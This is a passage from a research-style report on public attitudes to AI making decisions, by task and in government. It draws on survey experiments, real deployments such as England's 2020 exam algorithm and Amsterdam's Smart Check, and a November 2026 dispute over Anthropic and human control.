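The uses in the middle of the table mix the moral and the technical. Triage can decide who lives, yet it is rated less than half a point below a payroll system, though with about 70 ratings per item, a gap of that size could be chance. Crime prediction, which many scholars regard as one of the most troubling police uses of AI, is rated exactly neutral. The wording may be part of the reason. Participants read about AI that would "predict and prevent crimes", which sounds like a benefit, and the item didn't mention patrols in particular neighbourhoods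 or people whom the system wrongly picks out.

The wording about human oversight probably also affects the scores, but only to a limited extent. The sentencing item rules out human review, and the triage item doesn't mention it. But the customer service item, which specifies "without human involvement", scored 5.12, while the asylum item, which has no such phrase, scored 2.42.

### Five descriptions that predict the ratings

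Eriksson and colleagues wanted to know why the uses differ so much. From twelve candidates in a pilot study, they kept the five descriptions that best predicted acceptability: that a use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. For the 40 uses in organisations, the best-fitting formula is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduced accountability

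Each word in the formula stands for the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For criminal sentences the shares were 0.91, 0.20, 0.39, 0.50 and 0.62. The formula gives 1.83, and the real average was 1.85. For staff schedules the shares were 0.13, 0.83, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.37. The formula gives 5.71, and the real average was 5.70. In the formula, risk accounts for 1.28 points of the difference between the two uses, unnaturalness for 0.92, dishonesty for 0.77, benefit for 0.66 and accountability for 0.25.

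To check that the formula didn't fit only the items it was built from, the researchers fitted it to 99 items, predicted the acceptability of the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% when the formula used only risk and benefit. The sense that a use is unnatural or dishonest therefore helps predict acceptability beyond the fear that the machine will do harm, and better performance wouldn't obviously remove that sense.

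The 91.4% looks inflated, however. Some participants probably ticked whatever sounded bad about a use they disliked, since 39% called AI sentencing "dishonest" although the item involves no deception. If so, the descriptions partly restate the disapproval they are supposed to explain. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by averaging the ticks of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, giving both groups equal weight so that the balance of opinion could not affect the result. The five descriptions then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot for five tick-boxes. The two groups agreed fairly well about which uses are risky (a correlation of .69) but hardly at all about which bring a benefit (.20).

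The list also complicates the idea that a core of caring jobs is closed to machines. A robot that feeds children and changes their nappies scored 1.89, almost the same as AI sentencing, though for somewhat different reasons: 78% called the robot unnatural, and 62% thought AI sentencing reduces accountability. But relying on AI for emotional support in a personal crisis scored 4.25, the same as letting it manage one's finances. Marriage and family therapists, who do fairly similar work, are among the most protected occupations in Friis and Riley's survey. People may object less to a machine that offers support when no therapist is available than to one that replaces the therapist.

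People who had more experience with a use tended to find it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of .21 for uses in organisations. Eriksson and colleagues expect a loop in which accepted uses spread and familiarity makes them more accepted still. The loop would not raise acceptance of machines in asylum decisions and sentencing, because few people will experience those uses. However, a survey done once can't show whether experience leads to acceptance or the reverse, and people who disapprove of a tool have a reason not to try it.

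### Opponents who say that proof wouldn't move them

Friis and Riley asked people to imagine a better AI, while psychologists at the University of Toronto asked opponents of AI more directly whether any benefit would change their minds. Their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, begins with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines used moral language for AI about as much as for vaccines and genetically modified food, which have drawn moral opposition for decades. This is better evidence about journalists than about readers, and a headline about a faked video of a politician would presumably count as much as one about a machine judge.

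In the surveys behind the main claim, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Only 6 to 44% of participants opposed a given use outright. Most opponents gave answers that the researchers treat as signs of a moral motive. They would remain opposed whatever the consequences, didn't think the amount of AI use mattered, and thought it wrong everywhere. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered.

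If more than half of the opponents would not change their minds, this group makes up at least 3% of the public for the least opposed use and at least 22% for the most opposed one. A fifth of the public is too many to dismiss, but it can't by itself explain an average rating near the bottom of the scale, so most of the people who rated AI sentencing at 1 or 2 may well be open to persuasion.

Many opponents also gave practical reasons, even though they said no practical fact would change their minds. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues infer that the moral reaction comes first and the reasons follow. If they are right, studies that ask people to explain themselves will overstate the importance of objections about performance. Lee's participants, who said a hiring algorithm would only look for keywords, may have had a deeper objection they didn't state.

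A less dramatic explanation is that people don't accept the premise. Someone asked to suppose that AI has proved safe and beneficial may still answer no because they don't expect ever to trust the proof. A person can also have several practical objections, each sufficient on its own, so that removing one doesn't change their answer. In *Can We Think Clearly About AI?*, Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk, Inzlicht argues that practical worry can't explain resistance to uses as different as art and medical advice. But worry about the companies that make the systems could explain some of it, because the same companies are behind most of the uses.

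### Whether the answers forecast behaviour

People can say in a survey that they will never change their minds without having to act on it. The Toronto team therefore invited earlier participants back, one group after 75 days and another after 573 days, for a task. Each additional standard deviation of moralization was associated with 42% less use of AI, even though using it was to the participants' advantage.

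This is good evidence that the answers are sincere and last for a year and a half. It is weaker evidence of absolute refusal, because people who use AI 42% less are still using it. The two groups were also choosing for their own convenience. Their choices in a study don't show whether they would accept a benefits office that uses AI, and people usually don't get to make that decision. When the choice does affect others, behaviour can differ from survey answers in the other direction. In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, people handed a real donation decision to an AI slightly more often than people who only imagined doing so.

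Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment that addresses the question more directly. They planned to ask about 1,500 Americans in May 2026 to choose between human and AI decisions in either warfare or the courts. In half of the cases, a human can override the AI. The AI starts out as good as the humans, then improves by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in how well it works, how equally it treats people and how much it saves. Anyone still unconvinced is offered improvements of up to 100%. The share of "never-switchers", who reject every offer on every dimension, would be a direct estimate of how many people object on principle.

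The same participants then make a choice involving money. The researchers have set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against the use, such as Stop Killer Robots. A participant can leave the donation alone and receive 75 cents, raise or lower it by $50 and receive 50 cents, or cancel or double it and receive nothing. The researchers carry out the choice of one participant drawn at random. A never-switcher may have a firm opinion but be unwilling to give up 75 cents to double the donation. Even this test depends on people believing the percentages, and it is hard to picture a machine judge that is "30% better" at equal treatment.

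### A small closed core or a general stance

Friis and Riley's results suggest that people judge task by task, accepting machines in most tasks as the machines improve but still rejecting them in a small core of mostly caring work. The Toronto team's results suggest instead that some people have a moral stance towards AI as such and apply it to whatever use comes up. In the team's statistical model of answers about different uses, a single underlying factor best described people's moralization. People who thought AI art was wrong, for example, also tended to think legal AI was wrong.

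The difference between tasks and the general attitude to AI conflict less than they seem to, because they are different kinds of variation. Suppose one person rates AI sentencing at 1 and AI scheduling at 5, and another rates them at 3 and 7. Both rate scheduling four points higher than sentencing, and the first person rates each use two points lower than the second does. A researcher who averages the ratings for each task will correctly report a large difference between tasks, and one who looks at how people's answers go together will correctly report a general attitude to AI.

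Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between the items accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest comes from general attitudes, personal views on particular uses, and chance, which the paper doesn't separate. So the average rating depends heavily on the task, but two people rating the same task will still often disagree widely.

The strongest general moral objection to AI, that it is wrong whatever it does, can't be very common. The average repugnance score for file clerks is 2.17, so at most 29% of participants could have scored 5 or more, even if everyone else gave the lowest possible answers. The real share is surely much smaller. Most people who find an AI priest repugnant don't mind an AI file clerk.

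The uses covered in the Toronto surveys make it difficult to say more. People might reasonably care who they are dealing with in art, legal advice and romance, so a single factor might describe attitudes to all three well but not attitudes to timetables. The missing study would ask the same people about AI in sentencing, childcare, triage and staff scheduling, and whether any benefit would change their minds about each use. If a benefit could change their minds about scheduling but not sentencing, they object to what AI would be deciding, and if it could change their minds about neither, they object to AI itself.

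## Government tasks: opinions and reactions to systems in use

A city government could in principle use machines to time traffic lights, pay benefits, fine drivers or write a budget. Researchers have asked people about such jobs one at a time, and the answers only loosely match the distinction between technical and moral decisions.

### Opinion by task

A February 2023 survey asked American online workers how much they would support using a predictive algorithm instead of an official for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps, approving visas and choosing where to put street lights. Most opposed this. They were most wary of decisions that punish people and more open to decisions that help them, especially when the decision concerns a group rather than one person. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, also found that Americans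 accept algorithms more readily in decisions meant to assist people. A food stamp decision is a moral one, because a family may go without, but many people seem to see it primarily as help.

The survey of 100 uses of AI by Eriksson and colleagues covers several government jobs that fit neither pattern. AI that manages a city's traffic control, lighting or waste scored 5.13 out of 7, as expected for a technical task. But AI that manages electricity and water systems scored 3.51, about level with AI that decides who can have benefits. AI that runs air traffic control without human oversight scored 2.20, slightly below AI that decides asylum cases. Success at keeping aircraft apart can be measured, yet 85% of the raters ticked "risky". So people can reject a dangerous technical task about as firmly as a moral one, although a long safety record might change more minds about aircraft than about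 asylum.

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, measured how much performance matters to the public in decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Each of 4,784 Americans compared ten pairs of deciders, using a table that gave three figures for each decider: the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the percentages of White defendants and of minority defendants wrongly held. About a third of the participants always compared one human with one algorithm. The researchers drew the figures at random, so neither type performed better on average.

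Bansak and Paulson's participants picked the human 7.6 percentage points more often, or about 54% of the time. They picked an algorithm as often as an otherwise identical human if its crime rate was 8 points lower. In a parallel experiment on bank loans, the difference was only 4.3 points. The preference for humans was much stronger in Bigman and Gray's parole study, in which a randomly picked rating of the committee would be higher than one of the computer almost nine times in ten. The measures differ, though, and Bansak and Paulson's participants had to choose one of the two, so somebody who wanted neither could not show it. The table probably mattered too, because it showed people how well each decider did and left them less to imagine.

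The preference for the human also varied with people's prior beliefs and political party. About 40% of those who compared a human with an algorithm believed that humans are both fairer and better at keeping crime low in the real world, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Another 33% believed the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Both groups seem to have trusted their prior beliefs over some of the figures they were shown. The human led by 12.7 points among Republicans and 4.5 among Democrats.

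Participants gave little weight to equal treatment. In the pooled data, each extra percentage point on the crime rate lowered the chance that they picked a decider by 1.1 percentage points. Each extra point on the share of White defendants wrongly held lowered it by 0.6, and on the share of minority defendants by 0.8. Each extra point of difference between those two shares lowered it by only 0.2. Closing a 20-point gap would therefore raise the chance by about 4 points, roughly as much as wrongly holding 3 percentage points fewer of each group. Yet when asked directly, 26% had called fairness their top priority, more than the 20% who named low rates of wrongful detention.

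Average opinion can also hide the views of the people a system will affect most. The Max Planck Society describes surveys in which more than 3,200 participants chose between a human official with a long wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI that wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more claims. Many people would accept slightly more errors for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were much more reluctant. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An option to appeal to a human raised trust only slightly.

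Reactions also depend on contact with the public. *How government uses of artificial intelligence affect the perceived warmth and competence* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,569 Norwegians, who read about a teacher using AI to help assess students or an official using it to divide funds among schools. AI made both seem less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger for the teacher. The division of funds affects far more children, but few parents meet the person who decides it. If that result generalises, people will object more to machines in jobs that deal directly with the public than in administrative ones, regardless of which decisions are more important.

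In the survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), AI that brought clear benefits in routine tasks modestly raised trust in government (by 0.36 on the study's measure), but even this use left people feeling that they had less control.

### Replacing politicians

A general question about AI in politics can produce much higher support. In 2021, the Spanish university IE published a survey of 2,769 people in eleven countries, including China and the United States. Among the European respondents, 51% favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were opposed.

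American ratings of specific tasks suggest the opposite. Letting AI draft new policies scored 2.62, and relying on it to decide whom to vote for scored 2.11. Part of the difference must come from the countries and dates, but people may also answer the IE question based on their opinion of politicians. Someone who thinks members of parliament are lazy or corrupt can say yes without considering how an algorithm would vote on abortion. Similarly, in corporate compliance, people preferred a machine to an executive with a bonus at stake.

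The general question also doesn't specify what the AI would do, who would set its goals or whether voters could remove it. A parliament sets its own timetable, estimates what a tax will raise and decides who should pay it. Respondents may have had any of these tasks in mind, and the same person could want a machine to estimate the revenue and a human to decide who pays. The 51% yes result is better evidence of frustration with parliaments than of support for government by AI.

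### When a system is already running

People do not rate a government system on a scale before living under it, so their reactions have to be read from protests, votes and reversals. This evidence is rougher, and it overrepresents scandals because a system that causes no trouble rarely makes the news. The cases still help show when the public starts to treat a technical decision as a moral one.

For years, people treated liver allocation as a technical matter. American hospitals have ranked patients since 2002 by a score that uses blood tests to estimate their risk of dying within three months, and few people outside medicine took an interest. In 2018 Britain adopted a different score, which estimates how much life a transplant would add over the next five years. The five-year limit can change which patient appears to benefit more, though it looks like a statistical convenience. Suppose a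 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 60-year-old would live six months without one and ten years with one. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older 9.5, but within the five-year limit the younger gains only two and the older 4.5. In 2023, patients and journalists objected that the score put younger people at a disadvantage, and the argument became about whose years should count.

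The change was much faster with England's exam grades in 2020. The pandemic had closed schools, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide university places. The algorithm combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. This goal was statistically sensible and attracted limited attention until results day, when nearly 40% of grades were below the teachers' predictions. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had done. Students marched, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

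A 2016 investigation by the news outlet ProPublica turned court risk scores into a moral issue. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have had a higher-risk score. The developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. When one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness, so someone has to make a moral choice between them.

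In 2020, Californians voted down a plan to replace cash bail with risk scores. Bansak and Paulson point to an opposition campaign of about $10 million that presented the scores as discriminatory. The vote doesn't clearly show that the public rejects machine judges, because bail companies, which would have lost their business, paid for much of the campaign, and some opponents disliked this particular reform. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment, where unequal error rates mattered least. Perhaps people care more about discrimination when a campaign makes it the central issue than when it is one of several numbers in a table.

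Getting passengers across town is usually a technical task for a self-driving taxi. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a taxi run by the company Cruise, and the taxi then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about what happened. Its competitor Waymo kept operating and later expanded. The reaction was therefore directed at one company's safety and honesty rather than at machine drivers in general. However, passengers are a self-selected group, and the average American in the 2025 survey still leaned towards finding a car with nobody on board unacceptable.

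In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as minister for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. Checking whether bids meet a specification is mostly technical work, and distrust of officials who take bribes can make people prefer a machine. But opposition politicians attacked the appointment as unconstitutional, since a minister has to answer to parliament and a program cannot. The title gave Diella a moral role as well as a technical one, and the same tool without it would probably have drawn much less attention.

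Purely technical plans can also raise moral objections. A smart district that Toronto announced in 2017 would have used sensors and AI to manage energy, parking and waste. Residents and activists objected to the surveillance, and the developer, a sister company of Google, withdrew in 2020, citing economic uncertainty. Amsterdam suspended Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applications for signs of fraud. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to object.

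In most of these cases the system's goal stayed the same, but people became able to see who lost out and on what grounds.

### Exposure and information

If unfamiliarity causes much of the resistance, it should fade with time. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, were among the first to test this. They asked Americans whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing in a country writing a new constitution. People who had heard more about computers doing a task were more likely to prefer computers for that task. This pattern held in 16 of the 18 cases in one sample but only 7 in the next. Whether a human could override the computer made no difference, though it did in later work on judges.

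The researchers then tried to create familiarity by having 177 people read an article about kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are a poor match swap donors. Some versions added that computers already run some exchanges, that computers are thought to achieve higher success rates, or both. On average, ratings moved 0.49 points towards computers on a 5-point scale. But ratings also moved after a version that mentioned neither fact, so learning these facts cannot be the whole explanation. Participants answered the same question before and after reading, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The article also explained the exchange with a diagram, which could have made a life-and-death decision look like a matching puzzle.

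In a stronger test, either an algorithm or a member of staff assigned the online workers who rated parole and street lights in 2023 to a better-paid or worse-paid job. Of the 1,502 who finished, those assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on algorithms in public policy did not change, whether or not the algorithm had favoured them. People apparently do not judge government algorithms by how an algorithm has treated them at work. Workers whose job was to classify experts' positive comments about AI did become more supportive of its use in public policy several days later, though only by about 0.04 on a standardised scale.

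Longer discussion may have a larger effect. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, reports on a Deliberative Poll, in which citizens learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinion again. According to Arnesen, 207 residents of Norway considered AI for placing refugees in municipalities, for a welfare-to-work programme and for parole. Participants became more supportive overall, and comparison with a control group makes it likely that the event caused the change. Parole remained the least popular of the three, according to Eriksson and colleagues, so learning seems to raise support without removing the differences between tasks.

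Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, found that a strong majority preferred human decision-makers to algorithms in all six countries they surveyed, across ten mostly risky decisions. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while briefly describing the human's expertise increased it by 3. General reassurance seems to work less well. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a smart-city study in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support, and people's existing views on privacy and government mattered more.

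### Ten decisions of one city

The table uses an invented city to show how far a boundary between technical and moral decisions could guide a real one. The ratings are the ones Eriksson and colleagues collected for the closest item on their list, and the other columns apply the definitions used throughout this report.

| Decision | Rating (1–7) | Kind | Moral choice in the target or weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
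| Staff rosters | 5.70 | Technical | Who works weekends |
| Spotting fraudulent payments | 5.60 | Technical | How many honest people to investigate for each cheat |
| Timing traffic lights | 5.13 | Technical | How much a pedestrian's wait counts |
| Answering routine enquiries | 5.12 | Technical | Little or none |
| Coordinating flood response | 4.41 | Technical | Whom to reach first |
| Running the payroll | 4.22 | Technical | Little or none |
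| Issuing traffic fines | 3.70 | Moral | Already visible |
| Deciding who gets benefits | 3.59 | Moral | Already visible |
| Running the water supply | 3.51 | Technical | Which district goes short in a drought |
| Drafting new policies | 2.62 | Moral | Already visible |

Seven of the ten decisions appear technical, and five of those seven contain a moral choice. Individual rows are debatable; flood response, for example, might belong on the moral side from the start, since people already treated the order of repairs after a storm as partly a moral matter. But it is hard to argue that none of the seemingly technical decisions contains a moral choice.

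With traffic lights, such a choice can look small. Suppose that 40 drivers and 10 pedestrians wait at a junction in each cycle, and that a longer green for pedestrians would save each of them 20 seconds but make each driver wait 8 seconds longer. A program that minimises total waiting leaves the lights alone, because the change would save pedestrians 200 seconds and delay drivers by 320. If the city counts each second of pedestrian waiting twice, because pedestrians stand in the rain, the saving counts as 400 and the program makes the change. It does so only if the weight on pedestrians' time is above 1.6. Traffic data cannot determine what that weight should be, and few residents will ever learn that it exists.

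When people do learn about such choices, they judge them morally. In the experiments in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026), a company chose between an accurate but gender-biased algorithm and a less accurate, unbiased one for hiring or dismissing staff. The choice alone led observers to condemn or praise the company, and their approval of the unbiased algorithm depended on how much accuracy it gave up. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, likewise found that support for algorithms that even out results between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. The public would therefore have opinions about the particular trade-offs in a city's weights, which a question about "AI in government" cannot reveal.

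### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a February interview in which he said that people would want to leave "life-critical" cases to AI. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show machines crash less often than human drivers, it makes sense for humans to drive less or not at all. By the same reasoning, they argue, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse a machine that prevents disasters better than people do. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly defended human control.

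Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute such a view to him, in a post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He applied the same argument to governance by AI, but distinguished governing society from completing a specific task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei's post did not address the February remark about life-critical cases.

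Amodei separates authority over a society from particular pieces of work, while the experiments separate moral decisions from technical ones. The two distinctions give the same answer for staff rosters and for parliaments, but not for driving. Driving is the standard example of a mere task, but many people regard it as a moral decision once the risk of death is mentioned. Bigman and Gray's participants preferred a human driver by a wide margin when the question stressed life and death.

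For governments, the harder cases are rulings on individual people. A decision about one person's disability benefit is a specific task with a beginning and an end, but it is also an exercise of state power. An office could automate such rulings one type at a time and end up with government by AI without anyone proposing to let AI run society. It is unclear from the public statements whether this would be compatible with Amodei's insistence on democratic control. It might be if elected politicians wrote the rules and could change them, but it might not be if the person affected has a right to a human decision.

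### Three forecasts

Public support could stop at administration, with people letting machines run rosters, payrolls and traffic lights but keeping judgments about people and policy for humans. The best argument for this forecast is that some objections do not depend on performance. The case against autocracy holds even if the autocrat is competent, and many British respondents would prefer human case workers to an equally fast and accurate AI. The low ratings for drafting policy and for administrative judges also fit the forecast. But administrative judges and benefit decisions are part of administration, so this limit would divide the work within most public offices. It would also depend on the public not looking closely at the targets and weights used in the tasks machines are allowed to do.

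Others expect the boundary to move. Bansak and Paulson's participants had no preference between human and algorithm once the algorithm had a clear enough advantage, Norwegians became more favourable to AI after learning what it would do, and AI systems keep improving. Relabelling could help, as it may have done with the kidney exchange. But an advantage matters only if people believe it exists, and outside experiments voters are not shown the error rates of judges and machines side by side. Working under an algorithm did not change attitudes to policy. People can also start to see a technical task as a moral one, as happened in England when a single results day turned a statistical exercise into a question of justice. The boundary seems most likely to move for dangerous technical tasks such as air traffic control, where people mainly fear a failure, and least likely to move for sentencing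 and asylum.

The third possibility is that officials go ahead without public support. Delegating a painful choice can relieve the person who has to make it, and an automated procedure looks fairer when a human signs off on it, even after only a brief look. In a profile by the Columbia Data Science Institute, Raviv points out that citizens live with the consequences of algorithmic decisions and cannot opt out of them. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports a survey of about 4,000 people. Their preference for a human grew as the stakes rose from a coffee shop gift card to a large civil fine, but they also tended to stay with whichever decider they had at first. If an agency makes the machine the default, many people may therefore stay with it.

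Public backlash can limit the use of these systems. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after a system for detecting child benefit fraud contributed to false accusations against thousands of families, and England dropped its exam grading algorithm within days. How quickly a backlash comes probably depends less on the moral weight of the decision than on whether the people harmed can find one another. Hundreds of thousands of English pupils got their results on the same morning, and their parents could vote. People refused benefits or visas are told separately and may not know that a machine was involved, and many visa applicants cannot vote in the country that refuses them.
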